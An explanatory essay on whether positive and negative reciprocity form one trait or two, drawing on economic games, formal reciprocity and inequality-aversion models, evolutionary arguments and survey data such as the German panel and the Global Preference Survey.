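# Positive and negative reciprocity: one disposition or two?

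## What it means to call reciprocity one trait or two

Reciprocity is the tendency to answer kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. Economists, psychologists and biologists study it because it helps to explain why strangers keep promises that nobody enforces, and why people pursue quarrels in which they lose more than they could gain. In a verse of the Edda, a 13th-century Norse collection, quoted by Fehr and Gächter (2000) in *Fairness and Retaliation*, the poet says people should "meet smiles with smiles and lies with treachery", taking it for granted that one person would do both.

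Suppose Ruth's neighbour once fed her cat for a week. Years later, on the day he emigrates, she gets up at four in the morning to drive him to the airport. When a different neighbour scrapes her car and denies it, she pays for the paint and forgets about it. Omar accepts lifts, cakes and swapped shifts from his colleagues and has never returned any of them. But when a landlord kept £40 of his deposit, Omar spent £60 and two Saturdays getting the landlord fined, even though he had already moved to another city.

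Ruth shows positive reciprocity, a willingness to reward someone who has been kind to you, even when doing so requires a sacrifice and brings no future gain. Omar shows negative reciprocity, a willingness to harm someone who has been unkind to you under the same conditions. People with one trait but not the other surely exist, but researchers dispute whether they are unusual. If the people who return favours are mostly the people who retaliate, then a measure of either trait can serve as a measure of both, and a club full of grateful members will also punish its cheats. Neither conclusion follows if people like Ruth and Omar are common.

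### Acts, strategies and dispositions

Ruth's drive to the airport is good evidence because the neighbour was leaving for ever. Had he been staying, she might simply have been investing in the next week of cat food. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, calls that kind of repayment instrumental reciprocity: a person returns kindness to keep a profitable relationship going, or to earn a profitable reputation. Intrinsic reciprocity needs no such prospect. Guala, in *Reciprocity*, draws a similar line between weak reciprocity, which rests on long-term benefits and cheap ways of deterring cheats, and strong reciprocity, the thesis that many people both reward and punish at a cost to themselves without expecting future benefit. (The thesis already bundles the two kinds together.)

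The two motives are very hard to tell apart outside a laboratory because, as Sobel concedes, one can view almost any natural exchange as part of some longer relationship. Repeated interaction makes them hard to separate in a laboratory too. In *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014) had people play a game with no fixed last round and found that the sacrifices players made for each other broadly fitted forward-looking self-interest. To avoid this problem, most of the relevant experiments match strangers anonymously and let them meet only once.

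Fehr and Gächter define altruism as unconditional kindness, which, unlike reciprocity, does not depend on what the other person did. If Ruth would have driven any neighbour to the airport, whatever they had done for her, she is an altruist, and the trip doesn't show whether she reciprocates.

One act, even a costly one, does not establish a disposition, meaning a stable tendency that shows across situations. People also act on what they expect others to do. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, describe a person who would gladly match other people's contributions to a common project but contributes nothing because she expects them to contribute nothing. She looks like someone who would never contribute. Conversely, a selfish person who contributes for fear of punishment looks cooperative.

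### The games

Four games supply most of the evidence, and small details of their payoffs matter a good deal for what a researcher can infer.

EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes the original **trust game**, published in 1995 by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe. Two strangers start with $10 each. The first mover sends any part of that $10, the experimenter triples it, and the second mover decides how much to return. If the first mover sends $5, the second mover then holds $25. If she returns $7.50, they finish with $12.50 and $17.50, both better off than at the start. If she returns nothing, they finish with $5 and $25. A purely self-interested second mover always returns nothing, so a first mover who expects that sends nothing, and both stay at $10.

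Researchers read the money that second players return in a trust game as positive reciprocity, though part of it may be generosity. Brülhart and Usunier (2008), in *Verified Trust*, review experiments that add a control condition in which the second player can give money away but has received no trust to repay. In one experiment, 65 per cent of second players gave money in the trust game and 33 per cent did in the control. Steady altruism can raise a person's average return, so how steeply their returns rise with the amount sent is a better sign of reciprocity.

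Experimenters use the **ultimatum game** to measure negative reciprocity. A proposer offers a split of, say, $10. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; if she rejects, both get nothing. Turning down an $8–$2 split costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive sum. Experimenters often ask the responder in advance for her minimum acceptable offer. A higher minimum indicates that she is willing to give up more money to retaliate.

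In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each $3 and mutual defection $1, while a lone defector gets $5 and the partner nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. If one player moves after seeing the other's choice, cooperating with a cooperator costs her $2, because she could have had $5, so it is a sign of positive reciprocity. Defecting against a defector earns her $1 instead of nothing, so a purely selfish player would do it too. The plain game, played once, can therefore reveal costly kindness but not costly revenge. To measure revenge, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016), in *The Preference Survey Module*, let a player who had cooperated with a defector pay to reduce the defector's earnings.

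The **public goods game** has the same structure with more people. In the version that Fehr and Gächter describe, four players get 20 tokens each and choose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. Each player ends with 20 tokens if all keep their tokens and 32 if all contribute everything. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three end with 24 each and the fourth with 44.

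Free riders contribute little or nothing whatever others do, while conditional cooperators contribute more when others contribute more. To tell them apart, Weber and colleagues asked participants how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, so their answers did not depend on what they expected others to contribute.

Here too withholding is a poor measure of negative reciprocity, because a conditional cooperator who stops contributing out of resentment behaves just like a free rider who never started. So experimenters add a second stage with costly punishment, in which players see what each of the others gave and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. In Fehr and Gächter's version, a player pays one token to take away three. One of the three contributors could spend 4 tokens to take 12 from the free rider, which would leave them with 20 and 32 and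 narrow the gap from 20 tokens to 12. At a rate of one for one, which Weber and colleagues also used, spending 4 takes away 4 and the gap stays at 20, so anyone who punishes at that rate wants something other than a smaller difference in income.

### Three different claims

People who call reciprocity one trait may mean any of three things, and often slide from one to another.

The *one-parameter claim* is the theoretical claim that a single number in a model of human choice governs both rewarding and punishing. In *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, for example, one variable represents a person's emotional state towards someone else, where positive values mean gratitude and negative values mean resentment. Weber and colleagues discuss other models in which each person has one reciprocity parameter that stays the same across games, and a person whose parameter is zero cooperates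 or punishes only for material gain.

The *correlation claim* is about populations. It holds that people who score high on positive reciprocity tend also to score high on negative reciprocity.

The *common-causes claim* is that the same experiences, emotions and circumstances produce both tendencies, and that both have the same consequences.

The one-parameter claim could be true while the other two are false. Suppose everyone feels gratitude and resentment on the same scale, and a given amount of either moves everyone to act equally strongly. People might still differ in what triggers these feelings. Ruth notices every kindness and assumes that most slights are accidents, while Omar does the opposite. The same parameter would describe how both of them turn feeling into action, yet rewarding and punishing could be unrelated across a population of such people. The two would also have different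 causes and consequences. In the trust game, the money a second mover returns goes to the first mover, whereas rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game destroys the whole sum.

Two traits can correlate without reflecting a single parameter or having the same set of causes. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs because those who exercise one usually exercise the other, but arms and legs use different muscles, and a broken ankle weakens only the leg. Similarly, a strict upbringing might teach some children both to repay favours and to stand up to cheats, and a later betrayal might strengthen only the second habit. A theorist would need two numbers to describe such people, even though the numbers would correlate.

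In the remaining case, rewarding and punishing have common causes but are uncorrelated. Let F be how much a person cares about fairness and A how warm she is towards other people, and let the two vary independently. Suppose that rewarding depends on F + A and punishing on F − A. Both tendencies then have the same two causes, but their covariance is the variance of F minus the variance of A, which is zero when the two variances are equal. Warmth is arguably not a common cause in the intended sense, because it pushes the two tendencies in opposite directions. A cause that varies between occasions rather than between people avoids this objection. If an audience makes everybody more generous and more punitive, and both habits help the group to cooperate, then rewarding and punishing share a cause and an effect, but the most generous individuals may or may not be the most punitive.

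One of the claims does imply another. If a single parameter governs both rewarding and punishing and varies from person to person, then the people who reward should also be the ones who punish, provided an experiment holds beliefs and other influences steady. Weber and colleagues draw this prediction from the one-parameter models. A well-measured correlation of zero between rewarding and punishing would be strong evidence against those models. A positive correlation would be much weaker evidence for them, since two separate parameters could also produce it.

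### How measurement error weakens a correlation

Measuring each kind of reciprocity well is difficult. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely people's positions on one measure follow their positions on another. Any real measure contains noise, since a player may misread the screen, be in a bad mood or pick a round number. Noise changes how people rank on each measure, so the two rankings agree less than the true ones would.

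Reliability is the extent to which a measure ranks the same people in the same order each time. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, express it as the share of all the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is pure noise. The correlation a researcher should expect to observe is then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

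Suppose the true correlation between positive and negative reciprocity is 0.30 and each measure has a reliability of 0.60, which common guidelines rate as good. Measurement error would then reduce the expected observed correlation to 0.18, which is 0.30 multiplied by the square root of 0.60 × 0.60. Hedge and colleagues calculate that a study would need 84 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, and 239 people to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.18.

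The reliability of the reciprocity games may be below 0.60. Falk and colleagues had 44 people play them twice, a week apart, and reported correlations between sessions of about 0.43 for positive reciprocity and 0.44 for negative. If those figures are right, a true correlation of 0.30 between the two kinds would show up as about 0.13, and even a true correlation of 1, meaning a single trait, would show up as only about 0.44. The estimates are rough because the sample was so small, and the true figure for either kind could plausibly lie between 0.15 and 0.65. Still, they are a reason not to treat a small correlation as proof of two traits.

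A game can give the same average result in every laboratory and still rank individuals badly. Hedge and colleagues found this pattern in well-known tests of attention and self-control, and the same reasoning applies to games. If nearly every responder rejects an offer of 50 cents out of $10, the finding will replicate consistently, but it can't be used to identify the most vengeful responders.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula should recover the true correlation, but the result is unstable when reliabilities are low. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, simulated tests with a true correlation of 0.80 and got corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, about a tenth of them above the logical maximum of 1. Collecting more decisions per person helps, whereas recruiting more participants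 only makes researchers more confident of a figure that is too low. A game that two strangers play once may yield a single decision, so Falk and colleagues asked second movers in the trust game for a response to each amount they might receive, in two versions of the game, and averaged the answers.

All this assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If they are related, they can bias the correlation upward instead. Someone who ticks high numbers on every question, or who wants her answers to look consistent, will score high on both kinds of reciprocity for reasons unrelated to either. Falk and colleagues left a week between their games and their survey questions on the same preference, partly to limit such effects. A questionnaire that covers favours and revenge on the same page has no such gap, and may show a correlation larger than the true one.

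## The theories that treat reciprocity as one trait

The expectation that gratitude and revenge go together comes in large part from theory, although the first influential theory of reciprocity was cautious about it. In 1960 the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner proposed that every society has a norm of reciprocity. Hénaff (2010), in *On the Norm of Reciprocity*, quotes its two minimal demands: people should help those who have helped them, and should not injure those who have helped them. Both demands concern benefactors, so a person can satisfy them without ever retaliating. Gouldner also discussed eye-for-an-eye retaliation as a negative norm of reciprocity, but he left it to future research to determine whether this was part of the same norm or could vary independently.

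Gouldner also thought that people owe more for the same gift if they were desperate, if the donor had little to give, or if the donor acted freely and without seeking gain. Later theorists tried to express such judgements of kindness in a formula, and they usually used the same formula for unkindness.

In *An experimental test of a game-theoretical model of reciprocity*, Gallucci and Perugini (2000) treated the norm of reciprocity as an internal motivation that leads people to return both the benefits and the harm they receive. They had 74 Italian students play a prisoner's dilemma and then decide how much money to give their opponent. Students gave cooperators an almost equal share and defectors very little. Those more concerned with reciprocity may well have distinguished more sharply between the two. But giving a defector little also leaves more money for the giver, so it isn't costly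 revenge.

### Strong reciprocity

Around 2000 the economists Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Ernst Fehr, with several colleagues, developed the theory of strong reciprocity to explain why people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again. Conditional cooperators can't sustain cooperation by themselves, because they stop contributing once they see free riders go unpunished. If some people will punish free riders even at a loss to themselves, contributing becomes a better option than free riding, and cooperation can survive.

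This explanation requires enough people who reward and enough who punish, but they don't have to be the same people. A free rider who expects to lose 12 tokens for contributing nothing has the same reason to contribute no matter who takes the tokens away. Weber and colleagues make this point and add that in some models punishment sustains cooperation without any conditional cooperators. The theory therefore goes further than the explanation requires when it defines a strong reciprocator as someone who both rewards and punishes.

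### One weight for reward and punishment

Rabin (1993) expressed the idea of a single trait mathematically in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*. He wrote that the same people who are altruistic towards altruists also want to hurt those who hurt them. His main evidence for costly kindness came from public goods experiments, and for costly revenge from the ultimatum game. These experiments show that both behaviours are common, but not that the same people do both.

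Rabin's model and its best-known successors share a core:

utility = own payoff + weight × (the other's kindness to me) × (my kindness to the other)

Kindness is positive when someone gives more than a neutral amount and negative when they give less. The product of two people's kindness is positive when both are kind or both are unkind, so a person gains utility by answering kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. The weight on this product determines how much money she will give up to do so.

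Suppose a stranger can leave Nadia anything from $0 to $8. If the $4 midpoint is neutral, leaving her $8 is a kindness of +4 and leaving her nothing is a kindness of −4. Nadia can then raise or lower the stranger's earnings by $3, which costs her $1, or by $6, which costs her $3. Her own kindness is the change she makes to the stranger's earnings.

If her weight is 0.05, rewarding a kind stranger with $3 is worth 0.05 × 4 × 3 = 0.6 to her, which is less than the $1 it costs, so she does nothing. At a weight of 0.10, the same reward is worth 1.2, so she pays for it. At 0.20, a $6 reward is worth 4.8 and costs $3, and the net gain of 1.8 is larger than the 1.4 she would get from a $3 reward. When the stranger has been unkind, both kindness terms change sign, so every product stays the same.

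| Nadia's weight | After the stranger leaves her $8 | After the stranger leaves her nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | does nothing | does nothing |
| 0.10 | pays $1 to add $3 | pays $1 to remove $3 |
| 0.20 | pays $3 to add $6 | pays $3 to remove $6 |

If people differ only in this weight, an experimenter can work out how much each person punishes from how much that person rewards.

The same thing happens in more realistic games. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, apply one weight to the ultimatum game and to the gift-exchange game, in which an employer offers a wage and a worker then chooses how hard to work. Effort costs the worker money and earns the employer money, so a selfish worker makes none. In their ultimatum game, a responder offered a share c of the total, where c is less than half, accepts with probability

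c ÷ [weight × (1 − 2c) × (1 − c)]

or with certainty if this comes to more than 1. For an offer of 20 per cent, a weight of 1 gives a rejection rate of 58 per cent and a weight of 2 gives 79 per cent. In the gift-exchange game, let the wage be 0.5, let each unit of effort earn the employer 1, and let effort cost the worker half its square. Doubling the weight from 1 to 2 then raises effort from 0.45 to 0.56. The responder becomes more punitive and the worker more generous because the same number has gone up.

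### How the models differ

Rabin's formula contains no personal weight, but the size of the stakes plays the same role. He measures kindness on a fixed scale from −1 to ½, while material payoffs grow with a number X, so fairness matters less as X rises. In one of his games, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Each will go alone to their own favourite, out of hostility, only if X is below 1. In his prisoner's dilemma, both players will cooperate, giving up the gain from defecting, only if X is below ¼. Both the hostile and the cooperative sacrifice can therefore occur in equilibrium at X = 0.2, but neither can at X = 2.

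In *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004), people update their view of a partner's kindness as the game unfolds. Each person places a weight on reciprocity that can differ from one partner to the next, so a worker might reciprocate towards her employer but not towards an unemployed outsider. For any given partner, the weight is the same whether that partner has been kind or unkind. In their version of a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, a second mover whose weight exceeds 1 always repays cooperation, and one whose weight is below 0.5 never does.

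Falk and Fischbacher measure kindness by the gap between the two players' payoffs, and they reduce the kindness score when the other player had no real choice. They based this on a questionnaire in which 111 students in Zurich rated ways another person could split 10 francs with them, from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind). When the other person could choose any whole-franc split, the students rated being left 8 francs at +62 on average and being left 2 francs at −72. When those two splits were the only options, the ratings were +62 and −48.

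These ratings matter for testing a one-weight model, because a population that punishes more than it rewards can still fit the model. The same weight produces more punishment than reward when people perceive the unkindness as larger than the kindness.

Economists are still refining and using these models. In *Modelling kindness*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2019) revised their definition of kindness to fix a flaw that other researchers had found. In *Pay It Forward*, Chuan and Zhang (2025) drew on the work of Rabin and of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger to explain why people who have received a gift give to strangers.

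### Dislike of inequality

Chuan and Zhang also drew on a rival theory, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. Fehr and Schmidt explained much of the same behaviour by supposing that people dislike unequal outcomes. For two players their formula is

utility = own payoff − α × (the other's lead over me) − β × (my lead over the other)

Only one of the two leads can be above zero at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also assumed that β is at least 0 and less than 1.

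A responder who accepts $2 out of $10 ends up $6 behind the proposer, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α to her, while rejecting is worth 0. She rejects if α is greater than ⅓, whatever her β. In the trust game, a second mover who holds $25 while the first mover holds $5 gives up $1 and shrinks her lead by $2 with each dollar she returns. If β is greater than ½, she returns money until the two are equal, whatever her α.

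So punishing depends on α and repaying depends on β, but the theory assumes that β can't exceed α. Anyone who returns money in this example has a β above ½, so her α must also be above ½, and she will reject any offer below $2.50 out of $10. Someone with an α of 2 and a β of 0 will reject everything below $4 and return nothing. The theory therefore allows for Omar, who retaliates but never repays, but not for Ruth, who repays but never retaliates. Across a population, it would usually produce a positive correlation between punishing and repaying, though a weaker one than a single weight would.

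The theory also leaves out kindness. A second mover with a β above ½ would share a windfall as readily with a stranger who had never trusted her as with someone who had, so she is an egalitarian rather than someone who returns favours. Falk and Fischbacher describe an experiment that any theory of this type has difficulty explaining. Responders rejected an 8–2 split 44 per cent of the time when the proposer could have offered 5–5, but only 27 per cent of the time when the alternative was 2–8. Responders chose between the same outcomes in both cases, so someone who cared only about outcomes would have rejected the split equally often.

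### The type that evolutionary models leave out

Evolutionary biologists who simulate cooperation usually start with a population of fixed types and let the successful ones multiply. If people either cooperate with cooperators or don't, and either punish defectors or don't, there are four possible types:

| | Punishes defectors | Doesn't punish |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates with cooperators** | strong reciprocator | conditional cooperator |
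| **Doesn't cooperate** | *usually omitted* | selfish type |

Weber and colleagues point out that models of strong reciprocity explicitly exclude punishers who don't cooperate. Some also exclude conditional cooperators who don't punish.

These omissions build a correlation between cooperation and punishment into the models. The correlation is perfect if a population consists only of strong reciprocators and selfish types, 0.5 if it has equal numbers of the three usual types, and zero if it has equal numbers of all four. In a simulation without the fourth type, no individual can punish without cooperating. Such a simulation may show that strong reciprocators can survive against the types it includes, but not that evolution would bring cooperation and punishment together in the same individuals.

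The missing type wouldn't necessarily die out, either. Other theorists have modelled "selfish punishers", who contribute nothing but punish others for contributing nothing. They keep what they would have contributed and still benefit when other people contribute more.

### Is punishing a form of cooperating?

The main argument for leaving out the fourth type is that punishment is itself a form of cooperation, which theorists call second-order cooperation. The punisher gives something up, while everyone in the group benefits from the better behaviour that follows. Someone who won't contribute to the common project should be equally unwilling to help police it.

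The argument is much weaker than it looks. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, a player who contributes all 20 tokens gets 8 back and gives 8 to each of the other three, so she loses 12 and they gain 24. If she spends 4 tokens after the game ends to take 12 from a free rider, nobody gains anything. If the players never meet again, that punishment isn't a contribution to the group. Whatever motivates her to punish, probably anger, could motivate a free rider just as well.

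If the game continues, punishing may benefit the group, but it may also earn the punisher more than she spends. Suppose that losing 12 tokens persuades the free rider to contribute 20 in the next round. Each player then gains 8, including the punisher, who spent only 4. A completely selfish player would punish if she expected nobody else to.

The argument does apply when punishing costs more than it brings back. If it took 10 tokens to persuade the free rider, the punisher would lose 2 overall while the two bystanders gained 8 each. Punishing would then be a sacrifice for others, much like contributing. Even then, the conclusion follows only if she punishes to help the bystanders. A person who doesn't care about them but hates being taken advantage of would refuse to contribute and still punish. In Weber and colleagues' experiments, free riders punished about as much as conditional cooperators.

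### How each tendency could arise alone

The economist Robert Frank offered a different explanation of apparently irrational behaviour. He argued that a disposition to act against one's immediate interests can be beneficial if other people can recognise it. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) apply this idea to revenge in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*. Rejecting a low offer always loses money at the time, but if proposers can find out how little each responder will take, responders who accept low offers will receive them.

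Suppose a hard bargainer rejects any offer below $4, while a pushover accepts as little as $1. Proposers who recognise a responder's type offer $4 to the hard bargainer and $1 to the pushover, while proposers who can't tell the types apart offer everyone $3. The hard bargainer then earns $4 when recognised and nothing otherwise, and the pushover earns $1 when recognised and $3 otherwise. The hard bargainer earns more on average if proposers recognise types more than half the time. This advantage explains only how her disposition could spread, so she may still reject low offers purely out of resentment.

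Akdeniz and van Veelen also compared several models with laboratory results. In the models where being a rejecter never brings a benefit, the most common minimum acceptable offer is around zero, and higher minimums become steadily rarer. Real responders don't show this pattern. Two well-known models had produced fairly generous offers without such a benefit, but mainly because they drew new strategies at random from the whole range, from nothing to the full amount, which pushes the average towards a half. These comparisons are decent evidence that the willingness to reject needs its own advantage, but they don't prove that commitment supplies it.

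Frank's reasoning also applies to gratitude. In the trust game, a second mover whom others recognise as trustworthy might be sent the first mover's whole $10, which is tripled to $30. If she returns $15, she finishes with $25, whereas a second mover whom nobody trusts stays at $10. She gains from being the kind of person who repays, whether or not she would take revenge.

The two dispositions therefore solve different problems. A shepherd whose flock is easy to steal needs people to believe that he will retaliate, and a merchant who buys on credit needs people to believe that she will pay. *Negative Reciprocity and Coevolution* gives another account of revenge alone, in which groups pass codes of behaviour from one generation to the next. The two dispositions could still be correlated, but theorists need a further reason to expect this. For example, someone who lives by both herding and trade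 would benefit from both dispositions, and someone whose feelings show on her face can make both kinds of commitment credible.

### Two weights

The one-weight models need only a small change to allow for people who have one disposition without the other:

utility = own payoff + w × (the other's kindness to me) × (my kindness to the other), where w = w₊ if the other was kind and w = w₋ if the other was unkind

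Economists have since estimated models with separate parameters of this kind. If Nadia has a w₊ of 0.20 and a w₋ of 0.05, she pays $3 to reward the stranger who left her $8 and ignores the one who left her nothing, much as Ruth would. If the two numbers are swapped, she behaves like Omar. The older models are the special case in which w₊ and w₋ are equal for every person. If the weights instead vary independently from person to person, an experimenter cannot use how much someone rewards kindness to predict how much she will pay for revenge.

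## Questionnaires that score the two kinds separately

The easiest way to find out whether the two weights vary independently from person to person is to ask people. Since the early 2000s, psychologists and economists have written questionnaires that give each respondent one score for repaying kindness and another for repaying unkindness. Ruth and Omar would get opposite profiles on such a questionnaire, but they might both score in the middle on a single scale of reciprocity.

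### What the questions cover

Perugini, Gallucci and colleagues (2002), in *The personal norm of reciprocity*, developed a questionnaire that several later ones borrow from, and tested it on 951 people in Britain and Italy. It has three scales of nine statements each, for positive reciprocity, negative reciprocity and the belief that other people reciprocate. Respondents rate how true each statement is of them. *A New Measure of Interpersonal Exploitativeness* includes some of the statements, such as one about feeling bound to repay a favour and one about avenging a serious wrong as soon as possible, whatever the consequences. Another statement, on the positive scale, is about being glad to help someone who asks politely for information. Asking politely is hardly a favour, so this statement probably measures niceness as much as reciprocity.

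The German Socio-Economic Panel interviews thousands of households every year, so it uses a shorter questionnaire, with three statements for each kind. For positive reciprocity, respondents say whether they return favours, go out of their way for someone who has helped them, and would bear costs to help such a person. For negative reciprocity, they say whether they would take revenge for a serious wrong whatever the cost, make trouble for anyone who makes trouble for them, and insult people who insult them.

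These statements were chosen largely because they sounded right. To build the Preference Survey Module, Falk and colleagues instead tested 199 questions on six preferences, including both kinds of reciprocity. They put the questions to 409 students in Bonn, who also played the corresponding games for money, and kept the two questions per preference that together best predicted what the students did in the games.

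One of the two items selected for positive reciprocity was a hypothetical trust game, in which respondents say how much they would return for each of several amounts received. The other asked respondents to imagine being lost in an unfamiliar city. A stranger takes them where they need to go, which costs the stranger about €20, and refuses payment. Respondents are carrying six bottles of wine worth between €5 and €30, and they choose which one, if any, to give the stranger. The items selected for negative reciprocity were the respondent's minimum acceptable offer in a hypothetical ultimatum game and a rating of how willing they are to punish unfair behaviour even if doing so leaves them worse off.

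Hypothetical games take too long to explain over the telephone, so Falk and colleagues dropped them when they adapted the module for the Global Preference Survey, which covered more than 80,000 people in 76 countries. They also replaced the wine with an unspecified present. When they tested the questions on more than 220 people in 22 countries, some couldn't say whether they would punish unfair behaviour without knowing who had suffered from it, so the researchers split that question in two. In the final survey, the positive score gives roughly equal weight to the present and to a statement about returning favours. The negative score gives a weight of 0.37 to a statement about taking revenge and 0.31 each to the questions about punishing someone who treats you unfairly and punishing someone who treats others unfairly.

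The last of these items isn't strictly about negative reciprocity, because the person who punishes hasn't been harmed. Someone like Ruth, who shrugs off a scraped car, might still be furious on behalf of a bullied colleague. Half of the positive score comes from a choice between presents with stated prices, while the negative score consists entirely of self-ratings. The statement about returning favours also mentions no cost, whereas all three negative items mention one. Each of these differences could make the two scores less alike than the underlying dispositions are.

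### How closely the two scores go together

The German panel avoids most of these problems because its two sets of statements have the same format and each set mentions cost once. Egloff, Richter and Schmukle (2013), in *Need for Conclusive Evidence that Positive and Negative Reciprocity are Unrelated*, found a correlation of 0.002 between the panel's two scores.

Egloff and colleagues were responding to Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, who had reported that people who reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game are no more cooperative than others in other games. Egloff and colleagues' result supports this finding, though their title might suggest that they doubted it. A small laboratory study can't show that a correlation is absent. If a study of 100 people finds a correlation of zero, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.20, and correcting for measurement error widens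 that range to about ±0.33 if each measure has a reliability of 0.60. For a survey of 20,000 people, the corresponding ranges are ±0.014 and ±0.023, so the interval around Egloff and colleagues' estimate stays narrow even after the correction. Their result is very strong evidence that positive and negative reciprocity are uncorrelated in what people report about themselves, at least in Germany.

*Measuring Economic Preferences with Surveys and Behavioral Experiments* (Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among 1,167 students in Xiamen, Tehran and Nairobi, who answered a long set of questions that included the Global Preference Survey's. Their self-descriptions of the two kinds of reciprocity correlated at −0.02. Students who said they return favours also tended to say they give to good causes, with a correlation of 0.41, so the near-zero result wasn't because the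 answers were too noisy to correlate with anything.

In a Turkish adaptation of Perugini and colleagues' questionnaire, however, the positive and negative subscales correlate positively. For some respondents, repaying favours and avenging insults may belong to one code of honour, in which case the correlation would be real and would vary between societies. It could also come from the way people fill in questionnaires.

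### What could create or hide a correlation

The habit of agreeing with every statement raises the correlation between the two scales. If it accounts for a tenth of the variation in each scale, and nothing else connects them, the scales will correlate at 0.10. This might explain a modest positive correlation like the Turkish one, but it makes the German figure harder to dismiss, because the habit should have raised that figure too. Researchers can reduce the problem by wording half the items the other way round, so that a person who agrees with everything scores in the middle.

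The wish to look good has the opposite effect and lowers the correlation. Most people regard gratitude as a virtue and vengefulness as a vice, so respondents who want to look good will exaggerate their gratitude and deny their vengefulness. In principle, this bias could have cancelled a real positive correlation in the German data, but it would have to be very strong to cancel a large one. To turn a correlation of 0.30 into zero, it would have to correlate at about 0.48 with the positive reciprocity score and −0.48 with the negative one.

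A real trait could do the same. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* describes earlier findings that agreeable and conscientious people report more positive and less negative reciprocity. This resembles the earlier example, in which fairness raises both tendencies while warmth raises one and lowers the other. If agreeableness correlated at 0.40 with the positive score and −0.40 with the negative score, and the two scores were uncorrelated overall, they would correlate at 0.19 among equally agreeable people.

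Kosfeld and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of whether warmth hides a link between the two kinds of reciprocity, using self-described generosity as a stand-in for warmth. Generosity correlated at 0.41 with positive reciprocity and −0.10 with negative reciprocity. Holding it constant raises the correlation between the two kinds only from −0.02 to 0.02, so generosity, at least, isn't hiding much of a link. Even a larger increase would show only that grateful people would tend to be vengeful if they weren't also nicer, not that they actually tend to be.

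Ceiling effects are a more visible problem, because almost everyone claims to return favours. *A New Measure of Interpersonal Exploitativeness* reports a mean of 5.83 out of 7 (SD = 0.89) on Perugini and colleagues' positive scale and 3.83 (SD = 1.40) on the negative scale. At least half of the students Kosfeld and colleagues surveyed in Nairobi gave themselves 10 out of 10 for returning favours, so the item can't measure any differences among them.

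This kind of ceiling weakens a correlation but doesn't erase it. If gratitude follows a bell curve and an item gives everyone in the upper half the same score, a true correlation of 0.30 will still show up as about 0.26. A ceiling therefore can't explain a correlation as low as 0.002.

The ceiling also depends on who did the favour. When Kosfeld and colleagues asked about returning favours, average ratings in the three countries ranged from 7.9 to 9.0 out of 10 for friends and from 4.8 to 6.1 for strangers. Willingness to punish hardly changed, with averages from 4.7 to 5.6 for friends and from 4.6 to 5.0 for strangers. People evidently feel they owe repayment of kindness mainly to those close to them, but make no such distinction about punishing. Survey designers who want a wider spread of scores on positive reciprocity would do well to ask about strangers.

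### Whether the answers predict behaviour

These scores are of limited interest unless they predict what people do, and early evidence suggested that they do. Perugini and colleagues found that people with high positive scores and people with high negative scores behaved differently, depending on whether the other person had treated them well or badly and whether they could respond with a reward or a punishment. Gallucci and Perugini, in *Information seeking and reciprocity* (2003), used the same questionnaire to predict what people want to know before they act. Participants who were strongly motivated to reciprocate looked up how the other person had behaved, then responded in kind. The rest preferred information about the future of the interaction, or none at all, and behaved more selfishly.

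In Falk and colleagues' study in Bonn, two questions about positive reciprocity correlated at 0.58 with the amounts students returned in real trust games. Two questions about negative reciprocity correlated at 0.37 with a measure that combined students' minimum acceptable offers and their spending on punishing defectors. The games are so noisy that even a perfect questionnaire would correlate with them at only about 0.66, the square root of their estimated reliability. The positive questions came fairly close to this limit, and the negative ones got a little over halfway.

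Some of that success was luck, because the researchers had picked the best questions out of many for this particular group. In a separate group of 80 students, the positive pair correlated at 0.44 with behaviour. The researchers couldn't test the negative pair in the same way, because those students hadn't played the games for negative reciprocity.

The hypothetical games predicted behaviour best. The amount students said they would return correlated at 0.56 with the amount they did return, compared with 0.35 for the bottle of wine and 0.30 for the statement about returning favours. For negative reciprocity, the hypothetical minimum offer correlated at 0.34 with behaviour, self-rated willingness to punish at 0.16 and the statement about revenge at 0.11. The Global Preference Survey therefore measures negative reciprocity with self-assessments, which predicted it less well than the hypothetical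 game did.

Self-descriptions predicted real choices poorly in the first attempts to repeat the exercise outside Germany. Bauer, Chytilová and Miguel (2020), in *Using Survey Questions to Measure Preferences*, tested the Global Preference Survey's questions on about 100 people with low incomes in Nairobi. Hypothetical versions of the tasks for patience, risk and altruism predicted real choices well, but self-descriptions didn't. The survey has no hypothetical game for either kind of reciprocity, so its questions predicted neither kind well, and the study couldn't show whether such a game would have done better.

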